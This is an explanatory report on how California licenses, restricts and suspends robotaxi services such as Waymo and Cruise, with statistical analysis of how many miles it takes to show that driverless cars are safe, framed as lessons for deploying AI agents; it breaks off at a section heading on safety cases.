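# Robotaxi Permit Suspensions and Their Lessons for Deploying AI Agents

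## Robotaxis, their permits and the agencies that can stop them

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi that passengers order through a phone app. The largest American operator is Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It was running in 15 US cities in November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In California, a company needs permission from two state agencies to sell driverless rides, and either agency can withdraw its permission. Both withdrew permission from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, in October 2023. In November 2026, one of the two agencies barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep operating on city streets.

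A general-purpose AI agent is an AI system that carries out many kinds of tasks by taking actions, such as browsing, buying or running code. Robotaxis are worth comparing with agents, although much of what holds for cars will not hold for agents. Both act in the world without a person approving each step, and companies release both before anyone knows their rare failures. A fault that occurs once in a million trips or tasks will mostly appear after release.

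### How a robotaxi works

The automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving in a driverless car. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect the surroundings. Many times a second, software sorts the signals into lanes, traffic lights, pedestrians and vehicles, estimates where each moving object will go next, chooses a path, and sends commands to the steering and brakes. The California DMV's testing rules (*Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*) count all of this as driving and exclude only strategic decisions, such as picking the destination.

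The rules also use a scale of automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person in the driver's seat has to be ready to take over. At Level 4 the system handles its own failures, but only within set conditions. A Level 5 system would be able to drive anywhere. Robotaxis are Level 4, so the set conditions determine where and when they can drive themselves.

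Those conditions make up the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, hours and areas for which the company built the system. Domains can differ greatly between companies in the same city. Inside Global Tech's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* (2022) quoted the terms on which Cruise and Waymo could then carry paying passengers with a person in the driver's seat. Cruise could use selected streets in San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. Waymo could operate in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties at any hour, at up to 65 miles per hour. Neither could operate in heavy fog or heavy rain. Regulators grant permission for specific conditions like these and can withdraw it for some of them while leaving the others in place. A freeway ban, for example, removes only one type of road from the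 domain.

When a failed part or a change in conditions beyond its operating domain prevents a robotaxi from continuing normally, it should reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, low-risk stop. California's definition refers to reducing the risk of a crash, but a stopped car that is unlikely to hit anything can still block traffic. *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a California State Assembly briefing paper for a legislative hearing, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times on one night in December 2025, when a blackout put out San Francisco's traffic signals. Reaching the stop can also cause harm, as it did in October 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

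When a car gets stuck, remote assistance staff can respond to requests from the car or talk to people at the scene, usually without steering it. They might confirm that a lane is closed or give the car a new goal, while the automated driving system keeps driving. California's rules use a separate term, "remote driver," for someone who brakes, steers or accelerates from a distance in real time. After an incident, this distinction determines whether a person or the software is considered to have been driving. There can also be too few remote staff to meet demand. On the night of the blackout, city dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

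### The three permit steps

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the agency that issues driver's licenses, decides whether a self-driving car may use public roads. In 2012, the legislature passed a law allowing tests on those roads with a driver in the car. The DMV wrote the first testing rules in 2014, and in April 2018 it allowed driverless cars for testing and for service.

A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, a person in the car who can take over at any moment. A driverless testing permit then allows it to run the cars with nobody at the wheel, though this still legally counts as testing. Members of the public may ride in test cars if the company takes no money for the ride. The last step is the deployment permit, which lets the company operate driverless cars for the public beyond testing.

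California only recently began requiring companies to go through these steps in order. The rules, adopted in April 2026 and announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also require 50,000 test miles at each testing phase for ordinary cars, and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use).

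Few companies get past the first permit. By the Assembly paper's count, 36 companies held a permit to test with a safety driver in mid-2026, down from a peak of 58. Six companies had at some point received a permit for driverless testing, and three had received one to deploy cars with no human driver.

### Who decides what

A company with a DMV deployment permit still needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger carriers, including limousines, before it can sell rides. Under CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a decision proposed that September, a company first obtains its DMV permit and then applies to the commission as a "charter-party carrier." The commission runs four programs, a pilot and a deployment program each for cars with and without a safety driver. The deployment programs, added in November 2020, allow companies to charge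 fares and offer shared rides (CPUC, 2020).

The DMV mainly reviews how robotaxis drive, while the CPUC focuses on passengers. The two agencies grant permission separately, as Waymo's recent growth shows. On November 21, 2025, the DMV enlarged the area in which Waymo could operate, but CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* noted that service in San Diego still needed the commission's approval. The commission's approval of what appears to be the same expansion is dated August 14, 2026 (CPUC, 2026). It concerned Waymo's passenger safety plan, including how the company keeps unaccompanied minors from riding and what happens to riders when service breaks down.

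Because a robotaxi company needs permission from both agencies, either one can stop its business. Soon after the DMV suspended Cruise, the commission also suspended the permit it had issued, and Cruise could no longer carry members of the public, even for free, according to KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster.

Federal agencies regulate robotaxis as vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for all cars sold in the country, but it does not approve models before sale; manufacturers certify that their own cars comply. Once cars are on the road, NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates suspected defects and can force a recall. It does not license taxi services, and a robotaxi company does not need its approval to start one in a particular city.

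The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a separate body that investigates accidents, states their probable cause and makes recommendations. It cannot fine anyone, take a fleet off the road or order a recall, so it relies on others to act on its findings. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the board blamed the inattentive safety driver and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing causes.

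Cities have the least say over robotaxis. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers service beyond testing, requires a company to notify local authorities in writing of where and when its cars will run, but not to get their consent. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to serve the whole city commercially. That August, the commission authorized both Waymo and Cruise anyway. During the 2025 blackout, the mayor personally contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company get its cars off the streets, which suggests the mayor had no power to order it. KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* describes local officials and ride-hail drivers calling on the CPUC to hand control to local leaders.

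Local governments have gained a little power over robotaxis. Since the 2026 rules, local emergency officials can declare a temporary no-go zone, and a company has two minutes to direct its fleet out of it. Police can cite a driverless car for a traffic violation, though the notice goes to the company and the DMV and carries no set penalty. California has also passed a law, SB 1246, that penalizes companies whose robotaxis block emergency crews. The threshold is 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). Localities will be able to impose penalties of up to $10,000 from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). That maximum is small for a company of Waymo's size, and none of these powers lets a city decide whether the service runs.

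Other states require much less in advance. A 2021 Arizona law requires a company that wants to run driverless cars to file a plan telling police and firefighters how to deal with them, and a written statement that the cars meet federal standards, can obey traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition on their own. Arizona doesn't set a test mileage or review a safety case. Texas long required no state permit, but a 2025 law makes companies obtain an authorization for commercial driverless service. The authorization rests largely on the company's own statements, and the state's main leverage is the power to suspend it afterwards. Lighter entry rules attract business. The trade magazine article *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, published by CCJ, lists Texas and Arizona among the states to which California had lost ground in driverless trucks.

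### Suspension, revocation, restriction and recall

A suspension withdraws a permit until the holder meets set conditions, while a revocation ends it. The 2026 deployment rules narrow this difference by requiring the DMV to lift even a revocation once the agency is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem. A suspended permit can also remain on record for a long time. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, the commission's public list, shows Cruise as "SUSPENDED", although General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

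An operational restriction limits part of a permitted service, such as fleet size, road type, hours or weather. The DMV's rules have included this power only since April 2026. Before that, the DMV could suspend or revoke a permit, or ask a company to limit its service voluntarily. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and one had collided with a fire truck, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

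A recall is a formal notice to NHTSA, the federal regulator, that a vehicle has a safety defect. The remedy may be a software update that doesn't require taking the robotaxi to a garage. A recall does not by itself affect the state permit, but the company must send the DMV a copy of its defect report on the day it files with NHTSA, and the DMV may immediately suspend service for vehicles under an open recall of their automated driving system.

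State and federal regulators can therefore respond differently to the same fault. After a test car from Pony.ai, a self-driving car developer, hit a road divider in 2021, California withdrew the company's permit. The federal recall covered three vehicles, and NHTSA accepted the corrected code as a sufficient remedy.

The main occasions on which a state stopped or limited a company are these:

| Date | Company and place | What led to it | What the state did |
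|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Uber, Arizona | A test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian | The governor suspended Uber's testing |
| Late 2021 | Pony.ai, California | A driverless test car hit a road divider and a sign | The DMV withdrew permission for driverless testing |
| 2022 | Pony.ai, California | Problems with the records of its safety drivers | The DMV withdrew permission to test with safety drivers and restored it at the end of the year |
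| October 24, 2023 | Cruise, California | A car dragged a pedestrian, and the DMV found that Cruise had not disclosed this | The DMV suspended the deployment and driverless testing permits; the CPUC suspended the passenger permit |
| November 11, 2026 | Waymo, California | Cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to pass a police traffic break | The DMV barred driverless cars from freeways |

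The Waymo order covers both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so the company cannot resume freeway trips by classifying them as tests. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the order lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work.

Accounts of the Pony.ai cases differ on the legal label. The Assembly paper calls the 2021 action a revocation and the 2022 one a suspension, but it uses both terms for the DMV's action against Cruise, which received an order of suspension. None of the Californian labels fits Uber's case, because Arizona had required no special permit for testing. The governor stopped the company by letter.

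## How many miles it takes to show that a driverless car is safe

A regulator deciding whether to permit, restrict or suspend a robotaxi service needs to know how often the cars will hurt people. The most direct evidence is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, meaning the miles, trips or encounters in which they could have happened. Deaths and serious injuries are so rare per mile that a company can drive for years and record one or none, and a count that small is consistent with a wide range of true rates.

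### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has the same small chance, p, of killing someone in every mile it drives, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. It gets through one mile without a death with probability 1 − p, and through n miles with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The largest p that still gives the clean run a 5% chance satisfies

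(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For a tiny p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. This means that if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

The rule also applies to injuries. A company that drove the 50,000 miles of a California testing phase without injuring anyone would have shown only that its rate of injury crashes was below 60 per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 4 per million.

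*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculates how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. At the US rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would need 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's entire self-driving fleet then had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. The latest US rate, for the first half of 2026, is 1.02, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. That raises the requirement to about 294 million miles, because it takes more miles to show that a fleet matches a lower death rate.

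Showing that a car is better than human drivers usually takes much longer. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the car's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))².

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance that the test will detect a real improvement. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so small improvements take far more miles to prove than large ones.

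The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* replied to the RAND work by pointing out that large improvements in safety take far fewer miles to show than small ones. At the death rate RAND used, human drivers would have only a 5% chance of causing at most one death over 435 million miles. A fleet with a tenth of that rate would have a 92% chance. But 435 million miles is still far more than any company could drive before release, which was Kalra and Paddock's main point. They recommended other kinds of evidence, such as simulation and pilot programs, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

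By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. It drove nearly all of those miles after regulators had allowed it to carry the public. There was at least one death over that distance, so the rule of three, which assumes none, no longer applies.

Two people had died in crashes involving a Waymo car by the time the company reached 127 million miles. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got about 64 million miles per death, worse than the human average of about 80 million. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* objected that this counts a whole death against Waymo for any fatal crash it is part of, while the human figure spreads each death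 over all the vehicles in the crash. If human drivers are also counted for every fatal crash they are part of, they average about 56 million miles per fatal crash, slightly worse than Waymo's 64 million. In one of the two Waymo crashes, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo and a different car then hit the rider. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, divides each death among the vehicles involved, which leaves Waymo with 0.47 deaths.

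The Argument is right about the mismatch, but even after correcting it, the data can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Two events in 127 million miles are compatible with any true rate between about 0.2 and 5.7 per 100 million miles, a range that includes the human involvement rate of 1.8. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that the company might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. The fleet has since grown much faster than that estimate implied, and Koopman now expects a clear answer at around 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it cannot yet draw conclusions about deaths alone.

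### One pedestrian injury in five million miles

Cruise's driverless cars had covered far fewer miles, about 5 million, when California suspended the company's permits in October 2023, shortly after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's cars had been in other crashes with injuries, so the dragging can be used to estimate only the risk to pedestrians. One pedestrian injury in 5 million miles is 0.2 per million, but a single event is too little data to estimate the underlying rate well.

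Statisticians usually express this uncertainty with the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count when events are rare and independent. If Cruise's true rate implied 0.025 expected pedestrian injuries over that distance, the chance of seeing one or more would be 2.5%, and if it implied 5.57, the chance of seeing one or none would also be 2.5%. Dividing these expected counts by 5 million miles gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.005 to 1.1 pedestrian injuries per million miles, with the upper limit about 220 times the lower.

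Estimates of the human rate fall well inside this interval. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), puts human drivers' police-reported crashes with pedestrians at 0.08 per million miles on comparable roads. Waymo's estimate of the human rate of pedestrian injury crashes works out to 0.34 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues list two driverless Cruise crashes that involved pedestrians but don't report how badly anyone was hurt. Counting two events instead of one would shift the interval to about 0.05 to 1.4, which still contains both human rates. Cruise's cars might have been many times safer for pedestrians than human drivers, or several times more dangerous. The record couldn't show which, so the case for suspending Cruise had to rest on something other than its rate of pedestrian injuries.

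### Where the evidence stands

Ordinary injury crashes happen often enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo counts every crash in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of fault, and compares the total with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Through June 2026, it reports 82% fewer such crashes, or 841 fewer. Dividing 841 by 0.82 gives about 1,026 expected crashes for human drivers, which leaves about 185 for Waymo's cars. (Waymo's published rates, 0.67 against 3.77 per million miles, give nearly the same counts.) The 95% interval around 185 runs from about 159 to 214, far below 1,026, so luck cannot explain the difference. Waymo's cars had about 3 serious-injury crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

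The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, a 96% reduction. For front-to-rear crashes the reduction was only 48%, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 of the more serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

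The IIHS study is the best check from outside the company. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation off, or without a real crash (such as a parking gate touching the car), along with two whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, those Waymos had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years.

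Results differed between cities. The intervals below apply the Cruise calculation to the number of Waymo crashes in each one.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | 95% interval | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 0.75–1.56 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 1.01–2.30 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 0.43–2.53 | 4.01 |
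| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 0.44–13.0 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 0.99–1.64 | 4.06 |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the human average. San Francisco deserves more attention because the reduction there was only 35%, and the upper end of the interval for Waymo's rate is just below the human rate. The official estimate of human mileage in the area also jumped by 29% in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may be a data error. If so, the human rate for that year is too low, and the true gap could be wider.

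The study has other weaknesses. Deciding which crashes to count was subjective, and companies had redacted parts of nearly all the written accounts. But counting every "maybe" as a yes biases the comparison against Waymo, as does the fact that police appeared in the records of only 68% of the crashes the researchers considered definitely reportable. The results cover only city streets, not freeways, and only one company, because no other published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Some categories still have too few crashes to judge. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69.

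### Disputes over the human benchmark

All of these comparisons depend on a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers, which is harder to measure than a robotaxi's crash rate.

About a third of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, whereas robotaxi companies have to report their crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order, a federal order first issued in 2021. Waymo raises the police-reported human rate by 47% to allow for this, though it acknowledges that the national estimate behind the correction may not fit every city. Without the correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, which would shrink Waymo's advantage but still leave its rate 74% lower. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to its comparisons for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which show reductions of 95% and 82%.

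The choice of roads has a larger effect. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study's figure is 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Most of the rest probably comes from geography. The IIHS figure covers an urban area that includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gives extra weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, and dense neighborhoods have more crashes. Waymo's method is closer to a like-for-like comparison, but its result depends on a model. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below the IIHS figure. The comparison with the IIHS figure is harsh on Waymo, because Waymo's rate includes minor injuries of a kind that human drivers often leave unreported.

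Cruise's safety record looks very different depending on which human benchmark is used. Teoh and colleagues coded 41 of its driverless crashes, most of them in San Francisco, as reportable or possibly reportable. Over roughly 5 million miles, that is about 8 crashes per million miles, more than three times the human rate for the wider area. A benchmark weighted toward dense streets, like Waymo's, could be high enough to make Cruise look about average. Cruise never published mileage data detailed enough to settle this.

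Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's center for transportation technology, told Zipper that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, so comparing it with human driving in general was "not apples to apples." This is a good objection to comparisons with national averages. It applies less to Waymo's injury figures and the IIHS study, which exclude freeways for both Waymo and human drivers and so don't support any claim about freeway driving. Time of day also complicates the comparison, because official mileage data come as yearly averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, against 27% for human drivers. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, the comparison may be unfair to them.

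Koopman raised the issue of empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. About half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed in the IIHS study were empty. Waymo's reply, which answers most of the objection, is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the drop in airbag crashes is about as large as the drop in injury crashes.

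The result also depends on which human drivers the car is compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than average does not make a car "safe." When Waymo's researchers simulate individual conflicts, they use a stricter standard, comparing the car with an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. They can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's researchers and the insurer Swiss Re also compared Waymo's cars with drivers of recent car models, who make fewer claims than average. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than that group.

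### Who holds the data, and which software it describes

Liu also complained that there was no unbiased analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. The Argument correctly replied that anyone can download the crash records and the mileage. Waymo also publishes the report numbers of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can check its choices against NHTSA's records. The IIHS study has since partly met the call for independent analysis, but it still used Waymo's mileage because no federal rule makes companies report how far they drive. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the federal data system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

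Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, argues that safety figures mean little without information on how much remote staff help the cars. Remote assistance doesn't make the crash count wrong, but it means the crash rate measures the cars and their support staff together. That rate could get worse if the fleet grew faster than the staff.

The most serious methodological complaint is that Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its driving software, which it updates often. Koopman warned that a bad update could make the cars dangerous overnight, and proposed that companies "reset the odometer" after each major update. Waymo answers that pooling data is normal in vehicle safety research, that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown, and that splitting them by version would leave too little data for each. It relies on testing and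 a safety case to judge each new release.

At Waymo's present size, restarting the mileage count after each software update would set it back less than that answer suggests. The company added about 144 million miles between September 2025 and June 2026, or 16 million a month. Over 16 million miles, human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes and Waymo, at its current rate, about 11, so a month is enough to notice if an update has wiped out the advantage. Applying the rule of three to fatalities would take about 18 months without a death, and the software would have changed again by then. Koopman is right that Waymo can't prove any single version safe based on deaths, but it could quickly do so based on injuries.

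### Why a low average can hide a dangerous situation

Even a precise and fair overall crash rate may not reveal that a car handles a rare situation badly. The overall rate is an average of the crash rates in every situation the car encounters, weighted by each situation's share of the miles, so a situation that makes up very little of the driving has very little effect on it.

In a hypothetical example, a fleet drives 99.9% of its miles on ordinary streets and 0.1% in some rare situation, and human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles in both.

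| Situation | Share of miles | Fleet's injury crashes per million miles | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary streets | 99.9% | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Rare situation | 0.1% | 40 | 0.04 |
| All driving | 100% | | 0.64 |

The fleet's overall injury crash rate is 84% lower than the human rate, but in the rare situation the fleet is ten times as dangerous as a human driver. Over 100 million miles it would have about 64 injury crashes, only 4 of them in the rare situation. The average puts only a very loose limit on the rate in the rare situation. Someone who knew only the average and the 0.1% share could conclude that this rate was at most 0.64 / 0.001, or 640 per million miles, which is 160 times the human rate.

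There is some evidence of this pattern in real driving. Gizmodo described a study by the Smart and Safe Transportation Lab that matched crashes of automated and human-driven cars by their circumstances. The automated cars generally had fewer crashes, but their crash rate was 5.25 times that of human-driven cars at dawn and dusk and 1.98 times in turns. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Koopman argued that such risk "hot-spots", negligent driving, and the shifting of risk from one group of people to another matter to the public as well as the net rate. Waymo's failures at freeway work zones and around school buses also occurred in narrow situations like these, while its overall injury rate stayed low.

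Encounters are a better measure of exposure to such a situation than miles. If a fleet passes 3,000 work zones without an error, the rule of three puts its error rate there below about one in a thousand, however many miles it has driven elsewhere. Waymo's public data include miles and crashes but not how many work zones its cars have passed, so outsiders cannot do this calculation.

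## How regulators and firms decided that driverless service could begin

On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise lost its permits 75 days after the vote. Waymo's cars went on to have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The commission had put both companies through nearly the same review, which gave it little reason to treat them differently.

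### What the companies asked for

Both companies already had driverless cars on San Francisco's streets. Before the vote, according to CPUC (2023), Waymo could give free driverless rides throughout the city and charge for rides with a safety driver. Cruise could do the same, and could also charge for driverless rides in limited areas between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. CPUC had granted that last permission in June 2022, for 30 cars on selected streets at up to 30 miles per hour.

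Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) pointed out that the vote was mostly about whether the companies could charge fares. Fares also mattered for safety, because a company that bears the full cost of every ride has a reason to keep its fleet small.

CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) lists what Waymo had to file. Waymo needed a charter-party carrier permit, a DMV deployment permit, and a map of its operational design domain. It had to attest that at least one representative car had operated on California roads for 30 days since the DMV issued the deployment permit. It also needed a plan for telling passengers that the car had no driver and letting them decline the ride, and a passenger safety plan covering matters such as how riders find the right car and reach a person during the trip. Cruise already had a permit for paid driverless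 service, so under CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) it only had to revise its passenger safety plan for the larger service.

Neither company had to show that its crash rate was below any particular level. When the commission created the program in 2020, it declined to set performance targets and planned to reconsider once the industry was more mature.

### What San Francisco objected to

Three city and county bodies protested, including the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the buses and light rail. Between May 29 and December 31, 2022, 911 callers had reported 92 separate unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's. Some stops blocked buses and trains. Cruise cars had also obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency, run over a fire hose and driven into an emergency scene.

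The city couldn't work out how often these events happened relative to how much the cars drove. Companies did not have to report unplanned stops, and they had claimed confidentiality for so much of their quarterly data that the public saw only redacted versions. Most of the incidents did not involve Waymo, but the city wrote that it couldn't tell whether this was because Waymo's cars drove better or because they drove less.

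It asked the commission to define measures of readiness and to publish each company's results for 30 days before any expansion. Until then, it wanted the cars kept out of downtown and off the streets at rush hour, and it wanted fleets to grow in fixed increments. In a letter that Transport Topics quoted, city officials called the cars a "developmental technology that is not ready for unconstrained commercial deployment."

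Supporters far outnumbered opponents. The commission received 39 letters in favor of Cruise's request and 38 in favor of Waymo's. Many came from business groups and from organizations of blind and disabled people, whom driverless taxis could help get around more easily.

### How the commission reasoned

Commission staff decided that the city's filings were not valid protests, because a protest may not reopen an earlier commission decision or rest purely on objections to policy. They treated the filings as comments and responded to them. In the formal review, the commission then had to decide only whether each application was complete and whether the passenger safety plan was reasonable, and it found that both companies met both requirements.

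The commission agreed that unplanned stops and run-ins with firefighters were hazards, and that minor incidents could be early warnings of serious ones. But the 2020 decision had set no performance threshold, and the DMV had the authority to decide whether the cars could drive safely. The commission therefore refused to change the operating conditions the DMV had approved or to limit fleet size. It wrote that it expected the companies to be "thoughtful" about how they operated.

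The city had also calculated injury crash rates from public data, and argued that both companies' rates appeared to be higher than the average human driver's. The commission rejected the calculation because it covered only 790,000 miles for Cruise and 1.9 million for Waymo, and compared San Francisco streets with a national average. The commission added that three of the four Cruise crashes involved a car with a safety driver, and that in three of them someone else had rear-ended the Cruise car.

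These were good objections. Four injury crashes in 790,000 miles is about 5 per million miles, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 13. Waymo's current estimate for human drivers in San Francisco, 6.71, is well inside that range, and the lower figure from the insurance institute's study, 1.27, is just outside it. Cruise might have been better or worse than a human driver, depending on the benchmark.

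The commission was less strict with evidence that favored the companies. It was encouraged that Cruise had reported only five collisions under its paid driverless permit, none with injuries, and called the company's safety record good. Any objection that 790,000 miles are too few to show that a car is dangerous also applies to claims that it is safe. Even a record with no injury crashes over that distance would only have shown that the injury crash rate was below about 3.8 per million miles.

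An appendix to the resolution includes a June 2022 crash in which a speeding Toyota Prius hit a driverless Cruise car that had stopped partway through a left turn. People in both vehicles received treatment for minor injuries. The commission presumably left this crash out of its count because the car wasn't operating under the paid driverless permit.

The commissioners postponed the vote twice, in June and July. *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns* (Ionescu, 2023) reports that they voted 3–1 in favor after six and a half hours of public comment. Commissioner John Reynolds, who voted in favor, acknowledged that the data did not yet exist to compare the cars with human drivers, but believed the cars could make the roads safer. Genevieve Shiroma voted against, arguing that the commission knew too little about how the cars were affecting emergency crews.

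Six days later, San Francisco (2023) asked the commission to put Waymo's approval on hold and to rehear Cruise's. In challenging the Waymo decision, SFMTA argued that the commission had evidence of almost 600 incidents in which driverless cars interfered with traffic or other street activity, but had not investigated them.

### What neither agency examined

A car that stops in front of a fire station hits nothing and may have no passengers to endanger, so the problem could go undetected in both the DMV's review of driving and the commission's review of passenger safety.

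Cruise relied on this division in its reply to the city, arguing that the DMV was responsible for overseeing its cars' technical performance and San Francisco for enforcing traffic law. But Cruise claimed only that local officials could cite its cars for non-moving violations such as illegal parking, and such citations would do little about a car that drove into an emergency scene.

The DMV was also poorly equipped to notice the problem. Its 2018 rules did not require companies to report crashes under a deployment permit, though companies reported them anyway. The California State Assembly paper reports that the department knew of stuck cars only through social media and the news. The commission had thus deferred to an agency that did not regularly count the events the city was complaining about. Neither agency had to decide how many driverless cars San Francisco's streets could handle.

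### How the companies judged their own readiness

Neither agency had set a pass mark, so the companies themselves made the main judgment that the cars were ready. Under the DMV's deployment rules, a company certifies that it has tested its vehicles and "is satisfied" that they are safe for public roads. This provision remains in California DMV's *Express Terms*, the text of the 2026 rules.

The 2020 paper *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* divides safety into three layers: the hardware, the behavior of the driving software, and operations such as remote assistance and maintenance. Waymo's engineers look for hazards in each layer and test the cars in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. Managers then weigh all the results, rather than relying on a single score, and approve a release if they judge that it creates no "unreasonable risk." Cruise's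 2022 safety report described a safety case for its driverless cars and a safety management system, which airlines also use to find hazards and track them until they are resolved.

Both documents mostly describe a process, including the kinds of tests the companies ran. They give few numerical thresholds that an outsider could check, and they don't say how badly a car would have had to do for the company to hold it back. They also show that the formal approvals were only part of the decision. Waymo could have held both DMV and CPUC permits and still kept its cars off the road if its own managers were not convinced.

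### How a safety case works

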